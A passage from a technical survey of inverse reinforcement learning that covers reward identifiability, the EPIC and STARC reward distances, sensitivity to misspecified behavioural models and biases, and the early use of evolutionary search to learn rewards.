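The best policy under this table is still to move to B and stay there, even though the reward is 10 for leaving B and −10 for leaving A. The optimal values are −1 in A and 10 in B, which are the old values of 9 and 10 minus the potentials. Moving out of A is worth $-10 + 0.9\times 10 = -1$, while staying one more step first is worth $-1 + 0.9\times(-1) = -1.9$. In B, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 9.1. Each mistake still reduces the return by 0.9.

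### What each kind of demonstrator leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to the reward cannot be detected from behaviour under each of the three standard behavioural models. The table assumes that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor, the demonstrator's full policy and, for the noisy models, the noise level.

| Demonstrator | Hidden changes | What the learned reward gets right in the same environment |
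|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | Shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal | The optimal policies |

For maximum causal entropy, the formula given earlier for the rewards that fit a policy shows why they can differ only by expected shaping terms. It combines $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ with terms that depend on a freely chosen function $f(s)$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that this function is the demonstrator's value function, so each choice of values gives exactly one reward. Suppose two rewards produce the same policy but different values, $V_1$ and $V_2$. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels the policy term and leaves the expected shaping term for the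 potential $\Phi = V_1 - V_2$. The ambiguity is therefore one free number per state. The two-room world has four state–action rewards, and a policy supplies two independent probabilities, so two numbers remain free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where rewards can also differ on events of probability zero.

An optimal demonstrator reveals much less. The observer can assign any value to each state, then choose any rewards under which the optimal actions achieve those values and all other actions achieve less. If every value is zero, for example, the demonstrator's actions get a reward of 0 and every other action gets a negative reward. Such a reward encourages copying the demonstrator but may not reflect why B is a good place to be.

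Two rewards with the same optimal policy can rank imperfect policies differently, which matters if training stops before it finds the best policy. Suppose the learned reward gives 0 for the expert's actions, −1 for staying in A and −100 for leaving B. Starting from A, an agent that never leaves earns −10, while one that keeps alternating between the rooms earns about −474. Under the true reward, the alternating agent does better, earning 4.7 while the other earns nothing.

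Even the guarantee about optimal policies requires the demonstrator to take every optimal action sometimes. If it always picks the same one of two equally good actions, the observer can't tell whether the other is equally good or worse. Recordings also show behaviour only in the states the demonstrator visits. A demonstrator that starts in B and stays there never shows what it would do in A, so rewards for actions in A can be almost anything, provided they don't make A worth visiting.

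### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two reward tables, treated as lists of numbers, does not show how similarly they rank policies. The true and shaped tables above are about 13.5 apart, although they rank all policies identically. A reversed reward, which gives 1 in A and 0 in B, ranks all policies in the opposite order to the true one but is only 2 away from it.

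Better measures first remove the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. In 2021 Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which cancels shaping and then measures how closely the two rewards correlate. It doesn't use the environment's dynamics, so it can't cancel differences due to redistribution. The EPIC distance gives an upper bound on how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is correct. Skalse and Abate obtain stronger guarantees with a family of measures called STARC (standardised reward comparison), which use the dynamics.

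A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Cancel shaping and redistribution. One way is to fix any policy $\pi$ and replace each reward with the advantage of the action over that policy, $c(R)(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$.
2. Divide the result by its length, so that scaling makes no difference. If the result is all zeros, leave it as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards. Taking half the Euclidean distance gives a scale from 0 to 1.

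With "always stay" as the fixed policy, the true and shaped tables both become $(0, 9, 0, -9)$ after the first step, so the distance between them is 0. The reversed reward becomes $(0, -9, 0, 9)$, which is at the maximum distance of 1 from both. The first step is practical in large environments if the fixed policy's value can be estimated.

Skalse and Abate proved that a STARC distance between the learned and true rewards limits the loss from using the learned one. If an agent switches to a policy that scores higher under the learned reward, its loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, is at most a constant times the distance. They also proved a matching lower bound, so when the distance is large, some such switch causes a correspondingly large loss. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

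### When the environment changes

For the two noisy models, the learned reward is at distance 0 from the true reward in the environment where the demonstrator acted, so the ambiguity is harmless there if the behavioural model is correct (the next section drops this assumption). The same learned reward may fail badly in a different environment.

Suppose someone rewires room A so that "stay" leads to B and "move" does nothing. Room B works as before. An agent with the true reward would choose "stay" in both rooms, and from B it would earn 10. An agent trained on the shaped table finds a better plan by the table's standards. It leaves B for a reward of 10, returns from A by choosing "stay" for a reward of −1, and repeats. The table values this cycle at about 47.9 from B, compared with 10 for staying there. Under the true reward, the agent collects 1 only on every second step, which gives

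$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.81} \approx 5.26.$$

The shaping formula would still work after the change. When applied to the actual next room, it subtracts 10 for leaving A whichever button opens the door, so the potentials still cancel. But the table stores rewards only by state and action, and its entry of −1 for "stay" in A is based on the agent still being in A afterwards. In the rewired world, the STARC distance between the table and the true reward is about 0.63, up from 0.

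Other potentials can lead to worse behaviour. With $\Phi(A)=-10$, an agent using the table leaves B and never returns, for a true return of 1. With $\Phi(B)$ fixed at 0, the agent behaves correctly after the change only if $\Phi(A)$ lies between about −0.91 and 1.11, and the original behaviour gives no reason to prefer values in that range.

Skalse and Abate proved that this problem affects every behavioural model that predicts the same behaviour after redistribution, including all three standard ones. If the dynamics change in even a single state, then for any observed behaviour, the feasible set contains rewards that are as far apart as possible in the new environment. A related theorem from Skalse and colleagues shows that wherever the dynamics differ, a reward from the feasible set can give actions any expected rewards at all.

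Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid to show that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. An agent that tries to go right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work similarly. One reward might give 1 for each of the three squares on the right, while another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each of the diagonal ones. Both average 1 for trying to go right, so if the squares on the left have the opposite values, they produce the same behaviour. If the floor stops being slippery, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

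This example works only if the reward depends on the next state. A reward that depends only on the current state and action rules out pure redistribution, but Skalse and Abate point out that the expected shaping term can still be hidden in the reward table, as it was in the two-room world.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent can go from a start to a goal either directly or through a halfway point. Adding $0.9X$ to the reward for reaching the halfway point and subtracting $X$ from the reward for the next step changes nothing for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89, the same change makes the detour worth $0.01X$ more. Because $X$ can be any size, positive or negative, even a tiny change in the discount factor can reverse the agent's choice.

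These worst-case results show that the behaviour can't guarantee transfer, but an algorithm may still pick a reward that transfers well. For example, AIRL's state-only reward did almost as well as the true reward when the maze wall moved. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple, and the algorithm looks for simple rewards, the learned reward may well be close to the true one. Confidence in the learned reward then comes from the assumption about simplicity as well as from the demonstrations.

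### Watching the demonstrator under other conditions

The ambiguity arises because an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of what follows. Observing the same demonstrator under different dynamics, or with a different discount factor, can separate the two. Cao and colleagues proved that two such observations of a maximum causal entropy demonstrator can determine the reward up to a constant. Each observation gives a formula for the reward that contains one unknown value for each state. Setting the two formulas equal for every state and action gives a system of linear equations with twice as many unknowns as states. The method works if enough of these equations are independent to determine the unknowns up to a constant.

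The rewired two-room world meets this condition. Suppose the demonstrator has the true reward and an entropy weight of 1. In the original world, it heads for B 71% of the time from either room, and the shaped table predicts the same. In the rewired world, it still heads for B 71% of the time, but the shaped table predicts that it will leave A almost every time and B 98% of the time, so observations from the rewired world rule the table out.

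A known deadline can have the same effect. At the last step before it, the demonstrator's choices depend only on immediate rewards. One step earlier, they also depend on the value of the room it will be in next, so comparing the two steps reveals that value. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this determines a reward that doesn't change over time, up to a constant. In the two-room world, a deadline of two steps is enough. The method fails on the chessboard from the previous section, where the agent's square changes colour at every step.

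The observations need to differ enough to be useful. If two environments are nearly alike, their equations are almost the same, and Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can then cause large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a matrix-rank test for whether a set of experts and environments determines the reward. It also gives conditions under which the data suffice to train an optimal agent in a new environment even though the reward remains ambiguous.

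Using different discount factors also requires knowing them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studied experts who share a reward but have unknown discount factors. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors the researchers tried had its own reward that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. In other test problems, only the correct discount factors had a reward that reproduced the behaviour perfectly.

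Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner who can choose any dynamics for the environment can learn everything that behaviour can reveal about the reward in a logarithmic number of experiments. In an example with three states, the worst has reward 0, the best has reward 1, and the third has an unknown reward. The experimenter offers a choice between remaining in the third state and a lottery over remaining in one of the other two. Each choice shows whether the third state's reward is above or below the lottery's probability of the best state. Setting that probability to the midpoint of the remaining range halves the range each time, so ten choices locate the reward to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh also show that when only a fixed set of environments is available, picking the most informative one each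 time is nearly optimal.

### Restricting the reward, or asking for other feedback

Assumptions about the reward can also shrink the feasible set. If the reward in the two-room world depends only on the room, the shaped table is impossible, because it gives different rewards for staying in A and leaving it. AIRL relied on this assumption to recover the reward up to a constant, but the assumption also rules out a real dislike of walking through the door.

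*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers assumptions that the reward is sparse (mostly zeros) or has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns generate the whole table. Sparsity doesn't always identify the true reward. In the two-room world, the true table and a shaped version each have two nonzero entries. The true table has 1 for both actions in B, while the shaped version has 0.9 for moving out of A and for staying in B. Because the shaped version rewards the attempt to move to B, after the rewiring it leads an agent in A to press "move" forever and never arrive. Sparsity is more useful when the true reward has far fewer nonzero entries than its shaped versions.

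Imperfect demonstrators can help narrow down the reward if the researcher knows roughly how imperfect they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) treats each demonstrator as a constraint on the reward, with some slack for imperfection, and keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the constraints. If B is the better room, the demonstrator who waits one step in A before moving to B reduces their return by $0.9\,(R(B)-R(A))$. If the researcher knows that this loss is at most 0.45, then the gap $R(B)-R(A)$ is at most 0.5, whereas an optimal demonstrator's behaviour sets no upper limit on the gap.

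Asking people to compare pieces of behaviour gives a different kind of information. Suppose a person's odds of preferring one recorded clip to another depend on the difference in total reward, as in the Boltzmann model:

$$P(\text{clip 2 preferred}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,G_2)}{\exp(\beta\,G_1)+\exp(\beta\,G_2)},$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the clips' discounted rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved that enough comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward completely, except for transitions that can't happen. Short clips expose shaping because the potentials at their ends don't cancel. Under the true reward, one step of staying in A and one step of leaving it both earn 0, so with $\beta=1$ people would be evenly split. Under the shaped table they earn −1 and −10, and people would prefer the first about 99.99% of the time. Comparing only complete runs from the same starting state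 loses this advantage, since shaping changes all their returns equally.

Perfectly consistent answers are less informative than noisy ones, because if people always pick the clip with the higher total reward, their choices show the order of the clips but not the size of the differences. The strong result for noisy answers therefore depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues also proved that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever neither source contains all the information in the other. In a single environment, however, most sources leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined.

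### Choosing well when several rewards remain

If more data aren't available, the usual practice is to pick one reward from the feasible set and act as though it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option whose worst-case loss is smallest:

$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ L(r,x).$$

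Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set, and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ when the true reward is $r$. The option $x$ might be a policy, a prediction or a reward.

Suppose that $R(A)=0$, that $R(B)$ is somewhere between 0 and 5, and that the door again carries a penalty of 20. An agent in A gains $9R(B)-20$ by going to B. Going is safer than staying, because the most it can lose is 20 if it goes (when $R(B)=0$) and 25 if it stays (when $R(B)=5$). An agent that picked $R(B)=2$ from the feasible set would stay, and so could lose 25. Choosing at random at the start of each run, and going in 56% of runs, limits the agent's expected loss to about 11, whatever the true reward is.

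Many imitation methods, such as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, look for a policy whose performance stays close to the expert's under every permitted reward. Lazzati and Metelli found that when the aim is to output a reward, the most robust choice can lie outside the feasible set, much as the midpoint between two possible locations of a target may be a place where the target can't be.

The worst-case loss of the best option also measures how inadequate the data are for a given purpose. Lazzati and Metelli compute it with the Rob-ReL algorithm, which estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. The algorithm finds the largest and smallest differences in return that the feasible set allows and uses their midpoint as the estimate. The largest possible error is half the distance between them. The data and computation the algorithm needs grow only polynomially with the size of the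 problem.

One example uses a simulated person, Alice, and a three-lane road containing balls, squares and triangles, which she values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. By these values, always steering right is worth 0.39 more to her than always steering left. After six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, the feasible set of rewards still allowed this difference to be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Because that range includes zero, the feedback did not establish which policy Alice prefers. Rob-ReL estimated the difference at 0.2, with a possible error of 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

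## What happens when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

If the model of the demonstrator's behaviour is wrong, the learner may rule out the true reward, and more data will then only make it more confident in a wrong answer. With ambiguity alone, many rewards fit the demonstrations, but the true one is among them.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. A learner that doesn't allow for this mistake may infer that the student likes losing sleep and missing deadlines. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. If the learner thinks the student overvalues immediate pleasures, it may infer that the student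 enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

For example, suppose that in a version of the two-room world, going through the door carries a penalty of 2, which the learner is given, and each step in B gives 1 more reward than a step in A. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ but is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.5. Moving from A to B then gains only $0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 1$, which is 1 less than the penalty, so the demonstrator leaves A in about 27% of its choices. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, under which moving would gain nine times the difference between the rooms. It therefore infers from the 27% that the difference is about 0.11 instead of 1.

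With 100 recorded choices in room A, the learner's 95% interval for the difference would typically run from about 0.06 to 0.16. With 10,000 choices, it would run from 0.106 to 0.116. The true value is 1. The fit gives no warning either, because the wrong model predicts the behaviour in both rooms exactly. An assistant that plans with the learned reward and a discount factor of 0.9 keeps the person in A, although by the true reward moving would gain 7. (This is a mistake only if the person's short-sightedness is one. Someone who really cares that little about the future is better off in A.)

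### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. Let $f$ be the model the learner assumes and $g$ the way the demonstrator really acts. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$ and looks for a reward $R_H$ with $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

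1. Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are close enough for the purpose.
2. Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can also produce, so the learner never sees behaviour it considers impossible.
3. Any two rewards that give the same policy under $f$ are close enough too, so the learner would succeed if its model were right.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

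"Close enough" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies, that they rank all policies the same way, or that the STARC distance between them is at most some $\varepsilon$. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies necessary and sufficient conditions for robustness. The table gives these conditions for the first two standards.

| Model the learner assumes | Learns the right optimal policies if | Learns the right ranking of policies if |
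|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | only the noise level $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | (no simple description) | only the entropy weight $\alpha$ is wrong |
| Optimal | no error is tolerable | no error is tolerable |

Suppose a driver takes the best of three routes 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random between the other two, even though one is slightly slow and the other is dangerous. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly identifies the best route, but it infers that the other two are equally bad because the driver takes them equally often. If the driver usually takes an old route out of habit although a new one is better, the learner also misidentifies the best route.

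A wrong noise level doesn't change the ranking because it only rescales the reward. Under the third standard, the two noisy models are robust to an error exactly when the demonstrator's behavior matches what the model would predict for a slightly different reward.

Skalse and Abate proved that no continuous behavioural model guarantees that small deviations from the assumed behaviour lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. Both noisy models are continuous, so this applies to them. In the original two-room world, a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with an entropy weight of 1 goes to B 50.2% of the time if B is better by 0.01, and 49.8% of the time if A is better by 0.01, so opposite preferences produce nearly the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof relies on demonstrators who are close to indifferent, and suggest excluding very small rewards.

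### Small errors in the discount factor and the dynamics

Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are harder to dismiss. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. One of their constructions uses the previous section's choice between a direct route and a detour.

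Suppose the true reward is 1 for going directly and 0 for each leg of the detour. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ takes the direct route 73% of the time. Its discount factor is 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.89. The table shows two rewards that fit the behaviour equally well under the learner's assumption.

| | True reward | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 1 | 1 |
| First leg of the detour | 0 | −890 |
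| Second leg of the detour | 0 | 1,000 |
| Value of the detour at 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the detour at 0.9 | 0 | 10 |

If the learner chooses the alternative reward, an agent that plans with that reward and the correct discount factor takes the detour, while the demonstrator prefers the direct route. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 1, the maximum. If the learner assumed a discount factor of 0.899, rewards of −8,990 and 10,000 would have the same effect.

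A similar problem arises when the learner is slightly wrong about the dynamics. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms, and the learner thinks each is equally likely when the true probabilities are 51% and 49%. A reward of 1,000 for the first room and −1,000 for the second averages 20, but the learner calculates an average of zero, so the reward doesn't affect its prediction of the demonstrator's behaviour.

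Skalse and Abate proved that a behavioural model isn't robust to any error in the discount factor, however small, if behaviour can't reveal potential-based shaping. Nor is it robust to any error in the transition probabilities if behaviour can't reveal redistribution over successor states. Both results apply to all three standard models and to any permitted STARC distance below 0.5. Skalse and Abate expect most new behavioural models to have the same weakness.

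Like the earlier results on transfer, these theorems concern the worst case. A learner that prefers small rewards would pick the true reward in the example above. Restricting the reward also helps. In the two-room world with a door cost of 2, the reward has only one unknown, and a learner that assumes 0.9 when the truth is 0.89 underestimates it by about 10% at most.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they found assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model. They tested their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data. If their assumptions hold, better models of people reliably lead to more accurate inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate object that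 the result assumes a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and uses Euclidean distance, an unreliable measure of error. Many of the results also require a condition called strong log-concavity, and Hong and Bhatia leave open whether it usually holds.

### Demonstrators whose preferences change over time

All the standard models discount rewards exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, fits experiments on people and animals better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards gives 30. Going home is always possible and gives 0.

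With $k = 1$, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, so it beats going home. Once at the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, and going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals. People could respond to the conflict in three ways:

- A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises.
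- A *naive* person expects to exercise, buys the membership and then goes home.
- A *sophisticated* person foresees the change of mind and goes home without buying.

A learner that assumes optimal behaviour with exponential discounting can explain the naive person's behaviour only by inferring that buying a membership is no worse than going home. The person actually dislikes paying, and bought the membership because they wrongly expected to exercise.

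Knowing the correct discount function removes this error but still leaves the reward quite ambiguous. Suppose the learner knows that the person is naive, discounts hyperbolically and makes Boltzmann errors. The true reward fits the behaviour, but so does a reward of 1 for buying, 0 for exercising and −2 for what follows. Under both rewards, buying looks 1 better than going home, and exercising at the gym looks 1 worse.

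The two rewards lead to opposite advice if an assistant wants to help the person plan consistently, with an exponential discount factor of 0.9. Under the true reward, buying the membership and exercising is worth $-1 - 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9$, so the assistant should encourage exercise. Under the other reward, the best plan is to buy the membership and go home. Skalse and Abate proved that the same problem arises in nearly any environment where every run ends within a fixed number of steps. If the demonstrator and the planner weigh the next step differently, every reward in such an environment has an alternative that produces the same behaviour in the demonstrator but a different policy in the planner. They leave the case of a wrongly assumed discount function to future work.

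### Learning the reward and the biases together

Any fixed model of people will be wrong somewhere, but behaviour alone isn't enough to learn the model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns rewards into policies and contains all the person's skills and biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$.

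For any reward whatsoever, some planner produces the observed policy. In the two-room world, all of these pairs fit an expert who moves to B and stays there:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans well | B is better than A |
| Ignores the reward, moves when in A and stays when in B | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each of the expert's actions, 0 for the others |
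| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each of the expert's actions, 0 for the others |
| Plans as badly as possible | A is better than B |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs in the middle degenerate. Watching the person in more environments often resolves ordinary ambiguity, but it may not help here, because a planner can describe what the person does in every environment. Choosing a cautious policy can't protect an assistant either, because every policy has some possible reward under which it falls short of the best return by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

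Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs both, which is known as Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying a planner to its reward produces the policy. A program for the pair therefore needs only a few extra lines to become a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
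2. The degenerate pairs also need only a few lines beyond a program for the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. The true pair is probably much more complex, because it must specify every bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the planner would have to include the size of each effect.

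The first two steps depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character. The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions. The policy alone is therefore unlikely to determine those judgements.

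The last row of the table doesn't depend on this conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so describing a person as competently pursuing a goal is about as simple as describing them as incompetently pursuing its opposite. A preference for simplicity therefore can't be used to choose between the two descriptions. Counting the program's running time doesn't fix this, and neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward. Requiring the two to be similarly complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but a learner could still split the behaviour arbitrarily between a meaningless planner and a meaningless reward.

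### Adding assumptions or evidence

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what behaviour is reasonable. Observation alone can't supply these, so a learner needs some too. Shah and colleagues considered three: the person plans in the same way in similar tasks, the person is close to optimal, or the learner already knows what the person wants in some tasks. The first isn't enough by itself, because it also allows for someone who pursues the opposite of every goal in the same incompetent way in every task. Either of the others could rule that out.

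Evidence about how the person's brain reaches decisions might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These opposite rewards lead to the same action. Her decision procedure would distinguish them, because if she wants the money, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, whereas if she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates them from his behaviour and calls if they are bad. However, someone would have to work out which parts of her brain represent the cards, Bob and winning. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would be easier, but interpreting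 that behaviour again requires normative assumptions.

A third option is to consider only a short list of planners, such as ones with a few known biases. This excludes the degenerate pairs by assumption, but it brings back the original problem, since the person may have a bias that isn't on the list.

### Learning an unknown bias

Shah and colleagues tested whether these assumptions make learning a planner practical. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. There were six basic types: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident about where their moves would lead, underconfident about the same, naive hyperbolic discounters and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each type was simulated with and without Boltzmann noise. The planner was a neural network designed to imitate step-by-step planning.

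One method trained this network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. A second method, given none of these rewards, first trained the network to imitate optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator. The table gives the return from planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible return. The last column is for a method that replaces the network with an exact planner and assumes that the demonstrator is nearly optimal.

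| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Naive discounter, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |

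On average, learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption. But the network was a poor planner, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. The table supports that conclusion only for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did better than the learned ones despite its wrong assumption. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner often failed badly, and the learned planners did much better.

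The second method also depends heavily on the normative assumption. Its average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6% without the initial training on optimal agents, as one would expect if nothing prevents the learner from choosing reversed or meaningless explanations.

### Learning from a known bias

If the learner knows the demonstrator's bias, mistakes can be more informative than perfect behaviour. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated biased people by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, it modelled short-sightedness by lowering the discount factor, and optimism by making good outcomes seem more likely. It measured how much probability a Bayesian learner gave to the true reward in random problems with 10 states and 64 possible rewards. For every bias except one based on people's uneven response to gains and losses, a learner with the correct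 model of the bias did better at some strength of that bias than it did with a rational demonstrator.

In one driving simulation, a driver who planned only a few steps ahead revealed more about its reward than one who planned further. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much they valued speed. When it planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two other cars whatever its reward, so the learner gained almost no information. When it planned only three steps ahead, it left the road to overtake if its reward valued speed enough, and merged otherwise. Seeing which it did gave the learner about half the information needed to identify the reward.

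The same biases badly mislead the learner if it mistakes them for Boltzmann noise. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The learner infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. In the random problems, this kind of mistake could leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour.

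The model of the bias often doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. So did a learner whose model swapped two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limited number of planning steps.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered, and their true reward is unknown. Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve this, because the experimenters would have to decide how much biases affect the answers. If they got that wrong, they could misjudge both the person's preferences and the method's accuracy.

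## Where evolutionary search enters, and the first combined systems

Most of the methods described so far improve a reward with gradients or linear programs, which rely on knowing how a small change in the reward affects the objective. Evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate, so researchers can use it when no useful gradient exists.

The first section's population of room rewards is a simple example. Fitness jumps from 0 to 2 when $R(B)$ overtakes $R(A)$ and is flat everywhere else, so a small change to either reward almost never changes the fitness. Maximum entropy IRL avoids this problem by assuming a noisy demonstrator, whose action probabilities change smoothly with the reward. Fitting a reward's parameters therefore seldom requires evolution.

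The problem is harder to avoid when the objective is the result of a whole training run. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that a gradient would have to pass through the entire adversarial training loop, which generally takes too much computation. Program text is also difficult because no series of tiny changes leads from one line of code to another, so *GRACE* (2025), which infers rewards written in Python, uses evolutionary search. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, add that evolution suits problems with many local optima, where a gradient method can get stuck.

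The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Bai and colleagues describe an outer loop that varies and selects candidates, and an inner loop in which an agent interacts with the environment to score each candidate. If scoring a candidate means training a policy, 50 candidates over 50 generations require 2,500 training runs. Evolution also wastes information. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) note in *Bridging Evolutionary Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* that it usually scores a policy by its total reward over several episodes and ignores which states, actions and individual rewards produced that total.

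### What can evolve

Evolution can enter an imitation or IRL system in at least six places.

| What varies | A candidate | Typical fitness |
|---|---|---|
| The reward's parameters | A neural network that evaluates states | Agreement between the resulting policy and the expert's actions |
| The training data | A recording spliced together from others | Whether the recording has the intended quality |
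| The shaping term | A potential for each state | How well agents learn with the term added |
| The reward-assignment rule | A formula that turns a discriminator's output into a reward | How closely the trained policy's behaviour matches the expert's |
| The reward's code | A program | How well its rewards fit the demonstrations |
| The policy | A network or program that chooses actions | Task score, or resemblance to the demonstrations |

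*EvIL* (2024) evolves a shaping term, Chirra and colleagues evolve the assignment rule, and *GRACE* evolves the code, with a language model proposing the changes. Later sections cover these systems and evolved policies. The two early systems below evolve state evaluations and training data.

### Evolving rewards when the goal is known

Researchers were evolving rewards before anyone combined evolution with IRL, but they already knew what they wanted the agent to achieve. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward for a learning agent as

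$$r^* = \arg\max_r\ \mathbb{E}_E\big[F(h_{r,E})\big],$$

where $h_{r,E}$ is the agent's whole life history when it learns from reward $r$ in environment $E$, and $F$ is a known fitness function. They searched exhaustively through a grid of possible rewards.

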